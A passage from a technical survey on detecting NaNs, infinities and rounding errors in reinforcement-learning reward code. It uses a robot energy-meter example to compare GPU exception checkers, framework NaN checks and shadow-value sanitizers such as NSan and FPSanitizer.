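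GPU-FPX covers 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but not the 16-bit formats common in neural networks. It also misses results that underflow to zero, since zero is an ordinary value.

### FloatGuard: repeated runs on AMD GPUs

FloatGuard, by Miao and colleagues, automates the use of AMD's trap registers. It has the compiler output assembly code, a readable form of machine code, and adds instructions at the start of each kernel that clear the status register and enable traps for every exception except inexact results. The program runs until the first exception. FloatGuard records where the exception occurred, rewrites the assembly so that traps are off around that spot, links the program and runs it again. It repeats this until a run finishes without a trap.

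The team found exceptions in nine of the 56 benchmark programs. Nearly all of the artificial programs raised them too, but that is weak evidence about ordinary software, because those programs were already known to give different results under different compilers. The slowdown grows roughly in proportion to the number of exceptions, since each one requires another build and run. S3D, a combustion benchmark with 823 exceptions, slowed down the most because it also took longer to link.

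FloatGuard's repeated runs are practical only if the program behaves the same way each time. During training, the policy changes and the simulator draws new random numbers, so a second run may never reach the state that caused the first trap. FloatGuard is therefore suited to replay, in which the designer reruns a recorded rollout from the same start with the same actions.

Miao and colleagues also compared FloatGuard's results on AMD hardware with those of GPU-FPX on NVIDIA hardware. Four benchmark programs behaved differently on the two platforms. A ray tracer, for instance, raised exceptions only on NVIDIA, where the function that limits a value to between 0 and 1 is implemented differently. In one artificial program, a division underflowed to zero. GPU-FPX did not report the underflow, but FloatGuard did, because AMD hardware detects it. Finding no exceptions on one company's GPU is therefore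 weak evidence that the program will raise none on the other's.

### Exceptions that vanish before the output

Suppose the designer limits the energy-meter reward to 1,000:

```c
float reward = fminf(metres / energy, 1000.0f);
```

In the energy meter's NaN case, the division passes a NaN to `fminf`, which returns its other argument, so the robot earns 1,000 for doing nothing. NVIDIA follows the 2008 version of IEEE 754, which does not require minimum and maximum functions to pass a NaN on, as Li and colleagues point out. Because the final reward is finite, a test for NaN or infinity at the end of the step does not detect the error.

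| Case | GPU-FPX on NVIDIA | FloatGuard on AMD | Capped reward on NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | No report | No trap | 128 |
| Infinite | Reports the division | Traps at or just after the division | 1,000 |
| NaN | Reports the division | Traps at or just after the division | 1,000 |
| Frozen meter | No report | No trap | No charge for energy |

The 2019 version of FPChecker would also catch the infinite and NaN cases if Clang compiled the reward function. None of these exception checks catches the other two cases.

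A NaN can also disappear after a comparison, which evaluates to false when one of the values is NaN, so the program may take a branch that never uses the NaN. Li and colleagues also cite a routine in LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra, that can return a solution without NaNs from a matrix that contains them. To trace such cases, GPU-FPX has a slower second component, the analyzer, which inspects each instruction's inputs as well as its result. The analyzer labels an exceptional value as appearing, propagating or disappearing, and covers the comparison, selection and minimum instructions that BinFPE ignores.

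In one case, an equation solver returned only NaNs. GPU-FPX traced them to a division by zero inside cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Raising the smallest values on the matrix's diagonal removed the NaNs from the output, but the division by zero still occurred. The analyzer showed that a later instruction now selected another value in place of the NaN. This may be a deliberate safeguard, but the GPU-FPX team could not confirm it without the source code.

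In another case, the analyzer found that a NaN had entered a matrix multiplication through its input. The user's Python script had created an array without filling it, so it held whatever was already in GPU memory. The multiplication was working correctly, and filling the array with random numbers solved the problem.

### How many GPU bugs involve exceptions

*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju et al., 2025) classified 397 numerical bugs reported on GitHub. NaNs and infinities accounted for 48 of them, or 12.1 per cent. Another 31 involved overflow or underflow, some of it in integers, so exception checkers address at most a fifth of the bugs. About 60 per cent came from unsupported data types or faulty operators. In one bug outside those groups, a GPU data library converted −72,462.12 to the integer 13,437, a finite value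 that a test for NaN or infinity would not catch.

The bugs caused error messages in 45.6 per cent of cases, wrong results in 45.1 per cent and slow performance in 9.3 per cent. Wrong results are probably more common than that, because the study included only closed reports and so missed errors that no one had noticed.

The team also built a detector, GPU-NBDetect, which varies the inputs to a mathematical function and compares the GPU's result with the CPU's. It reported 226 bugs in 186 functions from four libraries, and developers confirmed 60. On NVIDIA's mathematics library it reported 84 bugs, while GPU-FPX with random inputs reported 15, but 48 of the 84 were rounding, conversion or data-type bugs, which GPU-FPX does not check for. The detector also counts rounding bugs generously, since it reports any difference above 10^-7, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit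 floating-point numbers in the range 1 to 2.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues counted 33 of GPU-FPX's reports as false positives, and they criticize existing tools because they test inputs outside a function's supported range. That is reasonable for judging a library, but in a reward function an unsupported input is a real fault if the agent can produce it.

Compilers for newer kernel languages are another source of errors. In languages such as Triton, the programmer describes operations on blocks of data, called tiles, and the compiler divides the work among threads. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined 301 compiler bugs from eight such frameworks. Only nine, or 3 per cent, concerned special values such as NaN, infinity or negative zero. Crashes made up 58 per cent of the symptoms and incorrect results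 36 per cent.

GPU-FPX should be able to check these kernels, because they also compile to NVIDIA machine code, but many of the bugs involve no exceptional value. In NVIDIA Warp, a framework for writing simulators, the compiler mishandled a `return` statement that should have ended the work on one item, so the thread stopped and skipped its remaining items. If each item were a robot, the skipped robots could keep their rewards from an earlier step, and every number would look normal.

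## NaN checks in PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow

Designers usually train the policy in PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow, machine-learning frameworks that run on both CPUs and GPUs. All three have built-in NaN checks that take a line or two of Python to turn on, without a special compiler or access to the GPU's machine code.

PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. To work out the adjustments, they use automatic differentiation. In a forward pass, they compute the loss and record each operation. In a backward pass, they go through the record in reverse and apply the chain rule to each operation to get the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

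### PyTorch: testing the gradients

PyTorch calls its check anomaly detection, though it has no special connection with reward anomalies. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.anomaly_mode* explains what the mode does, and PyTorch's *engine.cpp* contains the test itself. With the mode on, training runs as follows:

1. During the forward pass, PyTorch stores the file and line from which the program called each operation.
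2. During the backward pass, it runs a gradient function for each operation, starting from the loss.
3. After each gradient function returns, PyTorch tests its outputs for NaN.
4. At the first NaN, it stops with an error that names the gradient function, and prints the stored location of the matching forward operation.

The error is easy to misread. In the forum thread *How do I understand PyTorch anomaly detection?*, a user got the message that a convolution's gradient function "returned nan values in its 0th output" and asked whether the layer's input had become NaN. The reply explained that the NaN was in the gradient with respect to the input, not in the input.

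Step 3 tests only for NaN, so an infinite gradient passes. The first NaN may then appear several operations later, when the program multiplies the infinity by zero or adds it to an infinity of the opposite sign, and PyTorch reports the error at that later operation. PyTorch also doesn't test the results of the forward pass, so a NaN there goes unreported unless it makes a gradient NaN.

Each test is slow because the GPU has to send the result to the CPU before the backward pass can continue. According to PyTorch's *anomaly_mode.h*, anomaly detection carries a "significant performance penalty" and applies to all threads at once. PyTorch recommends disabling it in regular training runs. In version 2.6, it doesn't work with compiled autograd, which compiles the backward pass for speed.

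### JAX: running the function again

JAX programs usually compile whole functions with `jax.jit`, which merges many operations into one program, so Python cannot inspect the values between them. According to the JAX documentation, the `jax_debug_nans` option therefore first tests only the compiled function's output. If the output contains a NaN, JAX runs the function again one operation at a time and stops at the operation that produces the NaN. Outside compiled functions, JAX tests the result of every operation immediately.

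In the documentation's example, a function computes the logarithm of −3x² at x = 5. JAX finds a NaN in the output, repeats the calculation and raises a `FloatingPointError` that identifies the logarithm and its line. This repetition is more dependable than FloatGuard's reruns of a whole program because it starts from the same inputs, which in JAX programs include the random state. It can still fail to reproduce a NaN that arises only in the compiled version, such as one caused by the compiler rewriting a/b as a × (1/b). In that case, JAX prints a warning and continues.

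This method misses any NaN that disappears before the output. It also stops at NaNs that the programmer created on purpose. The JAX documentation recommends turning it on only for debugging because it copies so many values between the GPU and the CPU.

A similar option, `jax_debug_infs`, checks for infinities. Checking the output is less likely to catch infinities than NaNs, because dividing a finite number by infinity gives zero. The JAX documentation therefore suggests combining the option with `jax_disable_jit`, which turns off compilation and slows the program further.

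### checkify: errors as return values

An ordinary Python assertion doesn't work inside a compiled JAX function, because JAX compiles the function before it has any numbers to test, and XLA, its compiler, cannot raise errors. JAX's *The checkify transformation* describes how `checkify` works around this by rewriting a function to return an error value alongside its normal result. Each check becomes a true-or-false calculation that updates the error value, and the program raises the error afterwards, outside the compiled code.

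For the energy meter, a designer could write:

```python
from jax.experimental import checkify

def reward(metres, before, after):
    energy = after - before
    checkify.check(energy > 0, "meter rose by {e} J", e=energy)
    return metres / energy

errors = checkify.user_checks | checkify.float_checks
checked = jax.vmap(checkify.checkify(reward, errors=errors))

err, rewards = jax.jit(checked)(metres, before, after)
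err.throw()
```

`jax.vmap` applies the function to every robot in a batch. Here it wraps `checkify`, so each robot has its own error value and the message includes the robot's position in the batch, which GPU-FPX cannot report. If `checkify` wrapped `jax.vmap` instead, the whole batch would share a single error.

The hand-written check catches both infinity and NaN. The set `float_checks` adds automatic tests for NaN and division by zero throughout the function. JAX lists no automatic test for infinity, so catching an overflow still requires a hand-written check. The error value keeps only the first failure.

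`checkify` can also cover the energy meter's rounded and frozen cases, because the designer chooses the condition. The check could require the meter to advance by at least 100 spacings, which is 0.78 J at a reading of 100,000 J. That limits the rounding error from one addition to about half a per cent of the energy used. The steps of 0.01 J and 0.003 J would both fail. However, someone has to suspect the meter before they would think to write this check.

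Automatic checks on every operation add a lot of computation. Raising the error also makes the CPU wait for the GPU, whereas JAX normally lets the CPU prepare later work while the GPU runs. If the program never calls `err.throw()` or otherwise inspects the error value, the failure goes unnoticed.

### TensorFlow: stopping at the first bad result

TensorFlow has the strictest of the three built-in checks. After a call to `enable_check_numerics`, the program stops as soon as any operation outputs a NaN or an infinity, according to TensorFlow's *tf.debugging.enable_check_numerics*. The error includes the type of operation and the array's shape and data type. It also includes the number of NaNs and infinities in the array if TensorFlow is running operations one by one, or the source location if the operation is in a compiled function. The check covers only the thread that made the call, so a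 designer has to repeat the call in each worker thread.

The check's strictness is a drawback in reinforcement learning because some policies rule out illegal moves by adding minus infinity to their scores, which gives those moves a probability of zero. With the check on, a program that does this would stop the first time it ruled out a move.

A second tool, Debugger V2, records the history of a run on disk instead of stopping it. TensorFlow demonstrates it on a network that is meant to learn to recognize handwritten digits but stays near 10 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. The debugger listed 499 alerts. The earliest came from array 88 of 600, the output of a logarithm, where one of 1,000 elements was minus infinity because the logarithm's input, array 85, contained a single zero. Keeping the input above a small positive number fixed the problem.

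In a test of one Transformer model on a GPU, recording increased running time by about 15 per cent without any array contents and by about 50 per cent with a summary of each array. By default, the debugger saves only the last 1,000 arrays, so the first infinity may already have been discarded if the designer notices hours later that the policy has stopped improving. TensorFlow's list of known limitations also includes incompatibility with saving and reloading models, which makes the debugger awkward for long runs.

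### Why the error points at the loss

In the digit example, the faulty logarithm was part of the loss calculation, so the debugger could trace it. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, treat the reward differently. They raise the expected reward, which for a single decision is

J(θ) = Σ p(a) r(a),

where θ stands for the network's weights, p(a) for the probability that the policy chooses action a, and r(a) for the reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is

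∇J = Σ r(a) ∇p(a) = Σ p(a) r(a) ∇log p(a).

The second step uses the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p. JuliaDecisionFocusedLearning, which publishes optimization software, gives the same derivation with a general function in place of the reward. The last sum is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the algorithm can estimate it from rollouts. The reward only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, as in the basic REINFORCE update rule in PyTorch's *Probability distributions*, so PyTorch never has to differentiate the reward function.

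The reinforcement-learning library Tianshou puts this into code as

```python
loss = -(log_prob * ret).mean()
```

Here `ret` holds the returns, which are the sums of rewards from each step onwards. They enter the calculation as plain data. If a rollout has a NaN reward at step 500, the returns for that step and all earlier steps are NaN.

Suppose one return is NaN. The loss becomes NaN in the forward pass, but anomaly detection doesn't check it. In the backward pass, the gradients of the minus sign and the mean are ordinary numbers, but the gradient function for the multiplication multiplies by the returns and produces the first NaN gradient. PyTorch reports that `MulBackward0` returned NaN and gives the line that computes the loss. The division in the reward function does not appear in the report because it happened earlier, often in a simulator that PyTorch does not control.

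The error arrives before the optimizer changes the weights, so the designer can save the policy and the batch for replay. A check at the point where the environment passes its results to the training algorithm is better for finding the bad reward itself. The library Stable-Baselines3 has a wrapper for this, `VecCheckNan`, which tests actions, observations and rewards for NaN and infinity. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs* explains that the wrapper indicates whether the invalid value came from the environment or the policy. NumPy's error settings can't replace the wrapper because they don't detect a NaN that already exists.

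### Simulators that pass gradients through the reward

Some simulators are differentiable, so automatic differentiation can run through their physics and the reward function to calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. The record then includes the reward's operations, and anomaly detection can trace an error directly to them. In the energy meter's NaN case, the gradient function for the division returns NaN, and PyTorch prints the line in the reward function. In the infinite case, the same gradient function returns infinities, so any error comes later and names another operation. The check is also available in C++, and an example in the forum thread *Detect anomaly in C++* traces an error to a multiplication.

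A gradient can be NaN even when every reward is correct. JAX's documentation on `checkify` gives the example of x / (1 + √x) at x = 0, where the value is 0 and the true gradient is 1. The square root has an infinite slope at 0, and the chain rule multiplies that slope by zero, so the computed gradient is NaN. Applying `checkify` to the gradient function rather than the original function catches this, because it then checks the operations in both the forward and backward passes.

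The common protection against division by zero has the same weakness:

```python
reward = torch.where(energy > 0, metres / energy, 0.0)
```

For a robot that uses no energy, the reward is correctly 0. In the backward pass, however, PyTorch sends a gradient of zero to the unused division. The division's gradient function then divides that zero by the energy, which is also zero, and returns NaN. Checking the rewards for NaN doesn't reveal the problem, but anomaly detection identifies the division as the source. Replacing a zero divisor with 1 before dividing prevents the NaN.

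The slope of 1/energy is −1/energy², so rounding changes the computed slope from −10,000 to −16,384. The reward is off by 28 per cent and its gradient by 64 per cent, and NaN checks detect neither error. The frozen meter doesn't harm the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the addition to the meter as exact. The gradient therefore still favours using less energy, even though the meter doesn't move.

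### One bad reward in a batch of four

Many policy-gradient programs standardize rewards or returns by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. It also determines whether a NaN check can detect a reward anomaly.

If a batch contains rewards of 1, 2, 3 and infinity, its mean is infinity. Subtracting the mean gives minus infinity for the first three rewards and NaN for the fourth, because infinity minus infinity is NaN. The standard deviation is computed from these differences, so it is also NaN, and dividing by it makes all four results NaN. Without a check, the next update writes NaN into the network's weights and training visibly fails. The normalized batch no longer shows which reward was infinite, so the designer needs the original values to find it.

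A designer who has met this failure may add a small constant to the energy meter's divisor:

```python
reward = metres / (energy + 1e-12)
```

In the NaN case, the reward is now 0, which is correct. In the infinite case, the robot moves 1 m with a measured energy use of zero and receives a reward of 10^12.

With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10^12, the mean is about 2.5 × 10^11. The first three rewards lie about 2.5 × 10^11 below it and the fourth lies 7.5 × 10^11 above. The population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by four, is

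√((3 × (2.5 × 10^11)² + (7.5 × 10^11)²) / 4) ≈ 4.33 × 10^11.

Dividing by it gives about −0.58 three times and 1.73 once.

| Rewards | After standardization | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | Favours the better actions |
| 1, 2, 3, infinity | NaN, NaN, NaN, NaN | Fails visibly |
| 1, 2, 3, 10^12 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | Favours the anomalous action |
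| 1, 2, 3, 10^20, with squares in 32 bits | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Learns nothing from the batch |

In the third row, the update makes the anomalous action more likely and the other three less likely. Rewards of 1 and 3 can no longer be told apart, because 32-bit floats near 2.5 × 10^11 are 16,384 apart. Yet 1.73 is not much larger than the 1.34 of a healthy batch, so a plot of the loss would look ordinary. In a batch of *n* rewards, a single enormous value normalizes to about √(*n* − 1), or about 64 for 4,096 robots, whether it was originally 10^9 or 10^12.

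In the last row, the squares are too large for 32-bit floats and overflow to infinity, so the standard deviation is infinite and every result is zero. Computing the standard deviation in 64 bits would give the values in the third row.

The built-in checks respond to the infinite reward at different points, assuming that the framework also does the standardization:

| Check | 1, 2, 3, infinity | 1, 2, 3, 10^12 |
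|---|---|---|
| PyTorch anomaly detection | Stops at the multiplication in the loss | No report |
| JAX `jax_debug_nans` | Stops at the subtraction of the mean | No report |
| TensorFlow `enable_check_numerics` | Stops at the calculation of the mean | No report |
| Stable-Baselines3 `VecCheckNan` | Reports the reward | No report |

A limit on size would catch a value of 10^12. PyTensor, a Python library for mathematical expressions on arrays, has a checking mode that can treat "abnormally big values" as errors alongside NaNs and infinities. For a reward, the designer can base the limit on physics, such as the most efficient movement the robot could plausibly make, and apply it before standardization. The limit would still miss the rounded case, because its reward of 128 is as plausible as the correct 100.

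### Clipping that lets NaN through

Designers often write a reward cap, or clip, as a comparison:

```python
if reward > 10:
    reward = 10
```

This turns 10^12 and infinity into 10 but leaves a NaN unchanged, because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false and Python skips the assignment. A lower limit written the same way fails for the same reason, as does gradient clipping that shrinks the gradient only if its length exceeds a maximum.

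Capping a reward with `if not reward <= 10: reward = 10` turns NaN into 10, the highest reward available, because `NaN <= 10` is false and `not` makes the condition true. This is worse than using `if reward > 10`, which leaves the NaN unchanged. Python's `min` can do either, depending on the order of its arguments. It returns the first unless the second is smaller, so `min(reward, 10)` returns NaN and `min(10, reward)` returns 10. NumPy's `clip` and PyTorch's `clamp` preserve the NaN, so a later check can still find it.

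The designer should call `math.isfinite(reward)` before any clipping and treat a result of `False` as a fault. Replacing a NaN with a number would set the reward the agent receives for causing the fault.

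## Checking results against higher-precision shadow values

If a program computes a reward of 128 when the formula gives 100, the reward still passes every NaN and exception check because 128 is an ordinary number. To detect the error, a tool must compare the reward with a more accurate result. Shadow execution produces one by repeating the program's arithmetic in higher precision as the program runs. The higher-precision copy of a number is called its shadow value. If a number differs much from its shadow value, rounding has probably made the program's result inaccurate.

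### How NSan pairs each number with a shadow

A sanitizer is an instrumented build of a program that reports a class of faults while it runs. Courbet (2021), in *NSan*, presents one for rounding errors, developed at Google for the LLVM compiler framework. For each instruction that computes a floating-point number, the compiler adds another that performs the same operation on the shadows. A 32-bit number has a 64-bit shadow, and a 64-bit number has a 128-bit shadow. For the energy meter, the instrumented program computes both columns:

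```
Program, 32 bits               Shadow, 64 bits
after  = before + used         after_s  = before_s + used_s
energy = after - before        energy_s = after_s - before_s
reward = metres / energy       reward_s = metres_s / energy_s
```

NSan compares a number with its shadow when the program stores it in memory, passes it to a function or returns it from one. It doesn't check intermediate results that never leave a function, because many of them are inaccurate without affecting the answer. It also repeats every comparison, such as `energy > 0`, on the shadows and reports when the results differ, since a tiny error can make the program take a different branch. Each warning gives the number, its shadow, the size of the error and the chain of function calls that led to it, with source lines.

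For mathematical functions such as cosine, NSan computes the shadow value by calling the 64-bit version of the function. It can do this because the compiler recognizes the function by name. Repeating the steps of a 32-bit cosine in 64 bits would not give 64-bit accuracy, because its constants were chosen for 32-bit accuracy.

### Shadow memory and uninstrumented code

The meter reading and its shadow must both be stored from one step to the next. NSan therefore maintains shadow memory, a separate region with a place for the shadow of every number in the program's memory. For each byte of program memory, NSan uses two bytes for the shadow and a third to record which type of number the original byte belongs to and its position within that number. With these three extra bytes, an instrumented program uses four times as much memory.

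NSan needs the type records because programs can change memory without floating-point instructions. If a program overwrites part of a number with an integer, the records no longer describe a complete number. NSan then discards the shadow and makes a new one by converting the program's current value to higher precision. When a program copies a block of memory, NSan copies the shadows too.

Most programs call code that NSan did not compile, such as a closed-source physics library. To pass shadows between functions, NSan labels them with the address of the function that should receive them. If an uninstrumented function makes the call, the label doesn't match, and the receiving function creates new shadows from the ordinary arguments. The program keeps working, but NSan can no longer detect errors introduced before the call.

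For the energy meter, this means compiling both the reward function and the simulator with NSan. If an uninstrumented simulator updates the meter and passes the readings to the reward function, each new shadow starts equal to the rounded reading. The shadow difference is then also 0.0078125 J, and both rewards are 128. Python reward functions have a similar problem, because the usual builds of Python and NumPy are uninstrumented.

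### How large an error NSan accepts

A 32-bit number almost always differs slightly from its 64-bit shadow, so NSan needs a tolerance. LLVM's *nsan_flags.inc* sets the defaults, under which NSan ignores differences below 2^-32, about 2.3 × 10^-10, whatever the size of the number. Above that, it reports differences that exceed 2^-19 of the larger of the two values, about two parts in a million. Courbet's experiments used a looser relative limit of one part in 100,000.

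In the rounded case, the meter and its shadow differ by about 2 parts in 100 million, which is within the normal rounding error of a 32-bit number. If the tolerance were strict enough for NSan to report this difference, it would also report a large share of sound operations. The subtraction increases the difference to 22 per cent, and the division preserves it. NSan therefore reports the reward when the function returns 128 against a shadow value of 100.

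### Which energy-meter cases NSan reports

In the infinite case, the program computes an energy difference of zero, while the shadow value is 0.003 J. NSan reports this discrepancy if the program stores the difference, passes it to a function or returns it. However, an optimizing compiler may keep the difference in a register for the division. The next value NSan can check is then the reward, which is infinite in the program and 333 in the shadow.

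The check function in LLVM's source code does not report that pair. It computes an infinite error, multiplies it by 2^19 and tests whether the product is at most the larger of the two values. Both sides are infinite, so the pair passes. A NaN reward also passes by default, because NSan checks for NaN only if the user sets `check_nan`.

A later comparison can still expose the infinite reward. If the program caps rewards with `if (reward > 1000)`, the condition is true for infinity but false for the shadow value of 333, and NSan reports the disagreement. This comparison does not expose the NaN, because the condition is false for both NaN and the shadow value of 0.

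The designer can avoid depending on such accidents by requesting a check of the difference:

```c
void __nsan_check_float(float value);      /* provided by NSan */

float energy = robot.meter - meter_before;
__nsan_check_float(energy);
float reward = metres / energy;
```

With this line, NSan reports the rounded, infinite and NaN cases before the division.

NSan can also report the frozen meter, which every exception check misses. Suppose the meter and its shadow both start at 100,000 J. The program's reading stays there, while the shadow gains 0.003 J per step. At this reading, the relative tolerance allows an error of about 0.19 J. The gap is 0.189 J after 63 steps and 0.192 J after 64, so in an optimized build NSan reports the 64th store to the meter. With the looser tolerance of Courbet's experiments, the report would take 334 steps.

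The warning comes much earlier if the reward function subtracts the reading taken at the start of the rollout from the current one. After one step, the difference is 0 J in the program and 0.003 J in the shadow, and NSan reports the mismatch as soon as the function stores or returns the difference. If the penalty uses the raw reading, NSan reports nothing in a rollout of fewer than 64 such steps.

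| Case | Program | Shadow | NSan's default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | Reward 128 | Reward 100 | Reports the reward |
| Infinite | Energy 0 J, reward infinity | Energy 0.003 J, reward 333 | Reports the energy if it checks it, but not the reward |
| NaN | Energy 0 J, reward NaN | Energy 0.003 J, reward 0 | Reports the energy if it checks it, but not the reward |
| Frozen meter | Reading 100,000 J | Reading 100,000.192 J after 64 steps | Reports the reading at the 64th step |

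NSan can warn before the infinite reward becomes possible. At 50,000 J, the 32-bit meter records each 0.003 J step as about 0.0039 J. If the meter and its shadow are equal at that reading, the gap between them exceeds the tolerance after 106 steps, more than 15,000 J before such steps stop changing the meter's reading. An exception check would find nothing until the first division by zero.

By default, NSan stops the program at the first warning. If the user turns this off, NSan replaces the shadow with the program's value after each warning, so that one error doesn't cause thousands of reports. This replacement is unhelpful for the frozen meter because it returns the shadow to 100,000 J every 64 steps. Setting `resume_after_warning` to false keeps the shadow's running total, which correctly reaches 100,003 J after 1,000 steps.

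### What NSan found in real programs

Courbet first compared the tools on two ways of summing a long list of random 32-bit numbers. The simple loop adds each number to a running total, as the energy meter does. Kahan's compensated summation also stores the part lost to rounding in a second variable and includes it in the next addition. NSan gave one warning for the simple loop, whose returned sum had a relative error of 3.6 × 10^-5, and none for Kahan's method.

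FpDebug, an older shadow-value tool, checks every instruction and listed about a million discrepancies for each summation method. The largest error it reported in Kahan's method was a factor of about 10^28, in the variable that the method uses to store rounding error. The final sum was still accurate to about 3 parts in 100 million.

Courbet then ran the C and C++ programs from SPECfp2006, a standard set of scientific benchmarks. These are the numbers of instructions that each tool blamed for a relative error above 10^-5:

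| Program | FpDebug | FpDebug without the mathematics library | NSan |
|---|---|---|---|
| milc | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| namd | 100 | 72 | 415 |
| dealII | Could not run | Could not run | 21 |
| soplex | 53 | 50 | 2 |
| povray | At least 772 | At least 230 | 1,182 |
| lbm | 87 | 87 | 0 |
| sphinx3 | 383 | 27 | 22 |

All of FpDebug's reports on milc came from functions such as sine. FpDebug repeats the steps of these functions in higher precision without adjusting their constants. NSan's count for namd is large because many of the warnings arise inside one macro, which FpDebug counts once and NSan counts line by line.

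The counts don't show how many of the faults were real. Courbet inspected only a sample, and says that whether a report is true or false is open to interpretation. One of the real faults was in the ray tracer povray, which added numbers of very different sizes in a loop, the same problem as in the frozen meter. Only NSan caught it, probably because the compiler had vectorized the loop and FpDebug does not support some vector instructions.

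One of NSan's false reports came from code that resembles a common safeguard in reward functions. The program soplex computed a value that cancellation might have made inaccurate, then replaced it with a minimum if it was too small. NSan and FpDebug both warned about the calculation, although the program handled the error. For such cases, NSan lets users list functions or files whose warnings it should suppress.

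NSan's slowdown depends on the number format. It slowed a 32-bit version of Kahan's sum by a factor of only 2.3, because processors handle the 64-bit shadows in hardware. For a 64-bit version the factor was 17, because most processors have no 128-bit arithmetic and NSan has to do it in software. Optimized builds of the SPEC programs slowed down by factors of about 30 to 135, based on the ratios of Courbet's running times. This range leaves out soplex, whose normal run of 0.01 seconds is too short for a reliable ratio.

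Courbet describes NSan in the abstract as one to four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches. The upper end comes from comparing one run of NSan with 1,000 runs of a random-rounding tool. NSan was 6 to 53 times faster than FpDebug on the SPEC programs.

### NSan in today's LLVM

LLVM adopted NSan three years after Courbet's paper. Shaposhnikov (2024) merged it on 28 June 2024 and, after a build failure led to its removal, restored it with a fix the next day. The patch that Song (2024) reviewed in *Add numerical sanitizer* enabled NSan on Linux for x86-64 processors, and LLVM's *Enable NSAN on Linux only* (2024) withdrew support for Macs. Users turn NSan on with Clang's `-fsanitize=numerical` option.

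NSan is still in the development version of LLVM 24. LLVM's *NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp*, the source file that adds the shadow instructions, includes two options that Courbet's paper does not discuss. The first limits the checks to functions whose names match a pattern, but NSan still computes shadows everywhere. A designer could therefore check only the reward function and still detect a rounding error that began in the simulator. The second changes the precision of the shadows. On x86 processors, 64-bit floating-point values can have 80-bit shadows, which the hardware supports, but these add only about three decimal digits.

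The same file shows that NSan keeps shadow values for 32-bit, 64-bit and 80-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Clang inserts the checks into CPU code, so a designer whose simulator runs on a GPU would need a version of the simulator that compiles for the CPU.

### Other shadow-value tools

FpDebug checks compiled programs without recompiling them. It uses Valgrind, a framework that translates a program's machine code as it runs and can add instructions to it. FpDebug's shadow values have 120 bits of precision by default. Valgrind runs only one thread at a time, so a simulator that normally uses 32 cores would lose its parallel speedup and also be slowed by FpDebug's own checks. NSan lets the threads run in parallel.

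Like NSan, FPSanitizer, from Rutgers University, instruments programs during compilation, but it computes its shadow values with MPFR, a library for numbers of any chosen precision. *Debugging and Detecting Numerical Errors in Computation* (Chowdhary, Lim and Nagarakatte, 2020) describes the work that led to it. For each error, FPSanitizer draws a graph of the instructions that contributed to the result. In the rounded case, the graph would connect the wrong reward to the subtraction and the addition that lost the digits, whereas NSan's warning gives only the place where the error was detected. Herbgrind, a Valgrind tool, also traces errors back to their source.

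Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2021), in *Parallel Shadow Execution to Accelerate the Debugging of Numerical Errors*, divide the shadow work among processor cores. Their tool, PFPSanitizer, works as follows:

1. The programmer marks regions of the program to check.
2. The compiler creates a high-precision copy of each region, called a shadow task.
3. The program runs normally and writes its inputs, memory addresses and branch decisions to a queue.
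4. Other cores read the queue and carry out the shadow tasks, taking the same branches as the program.
5. When a shadow task needs a number that it has not computed itself, it starts from the program's value.

Step 5 lets many tasks run at once, because none has to wait for an earlier one. It also discards any error from before the region. If each simulation step were its own region, a task could detect the lost 0.003 J by subtracting two readings within the step, but not the 3 J missing from the raw reading after 1,000 steps, because each task would start from the program's value of 100,000 J. Detecting the 3 J loss requires one region that spans many steps. If the programmer marks no regions, the whole program becomes a single task, and the speedup over FPSanitizer is at most a factor of two.

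EFTSanitizer avoids high-precision numbers altogether. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2022), in *Fast Shadow Execution for Debugging Numerical Errors using Error Free Transformations*, rely on the fact that the rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, unless the addition overflows. A few ordinary operations can recover it exactly. If *a* is at least as large as *b* in magnitude and *s* is the rounded sum, the lost part is

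e = b − (s − a).

For the frozen meter, *a* = 100,000, *b* = 0.003 and *s* = 100,000. The difference *s* − *a* is 0, so *e* = 0.003, the whole amount the meter failed to record. In the rounded case, *s* − *a* = 0.0078125 and *e* = 0.01 − 0.0078125 = 0.0021875. Similar formulas exist for other operations.

EFTSanitizer stores such an error with each number and combines the errors as the calculation proceeds. After 1,000 steps, the frozen meter would read 100,000 J, with a stored error of about 3 J. The sums of errors are also rounded, so the reported sizes are less exact than FPSanitizer's. Chowdhary (2022) found that EFTSanitizer still detected every error that FPSanitizer did, as reported in *Fast Methods to Detect and Debug Numerical Errors with Shadow Execution*.

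EFTSanitizer can also start partway through a run. A designer could run the simulator at closer to normal speed until the meter passes 65,536 J, then turn on the shadow calculation. This would miss anything the meter lost earlier but fully check every step after that.

The published slowdowns come from different programs and machines. In this table, dashes mark figures from an overview table or an abstract that names no program or machine:

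| Tool | How it computes the reference | Slowdown | Benchmark | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSan, 32-bit program | 64-bit hardware arithmetic | 2.3 | Kahan's sum, 1 million numbers | 6-core Xeon, 3.5 GHz |
| NSan, 64-bit program | 128-bit software arithmetic | 17 | Kahan's sum, 1 million numbers | 6-core Xeon, 3.5 GHz |
| NSan | Mostly 128-bit software arithmetic | About 30–135 | Six SPECfp2006 programs | 6-core Xeon, 3.5 GHz |
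| FpDebug | Software, set to 64 bits | 477 | Kahan's sum, 1 million numbers | 6-core Xeon, 3.5 GHz |
| FpDebug | Software | About 345–914 | Five SPECfp2006 programs | 6-core Xeon, 3.5 GHz |
| FPSanitizer | MPFR | Over 100 | – | – |
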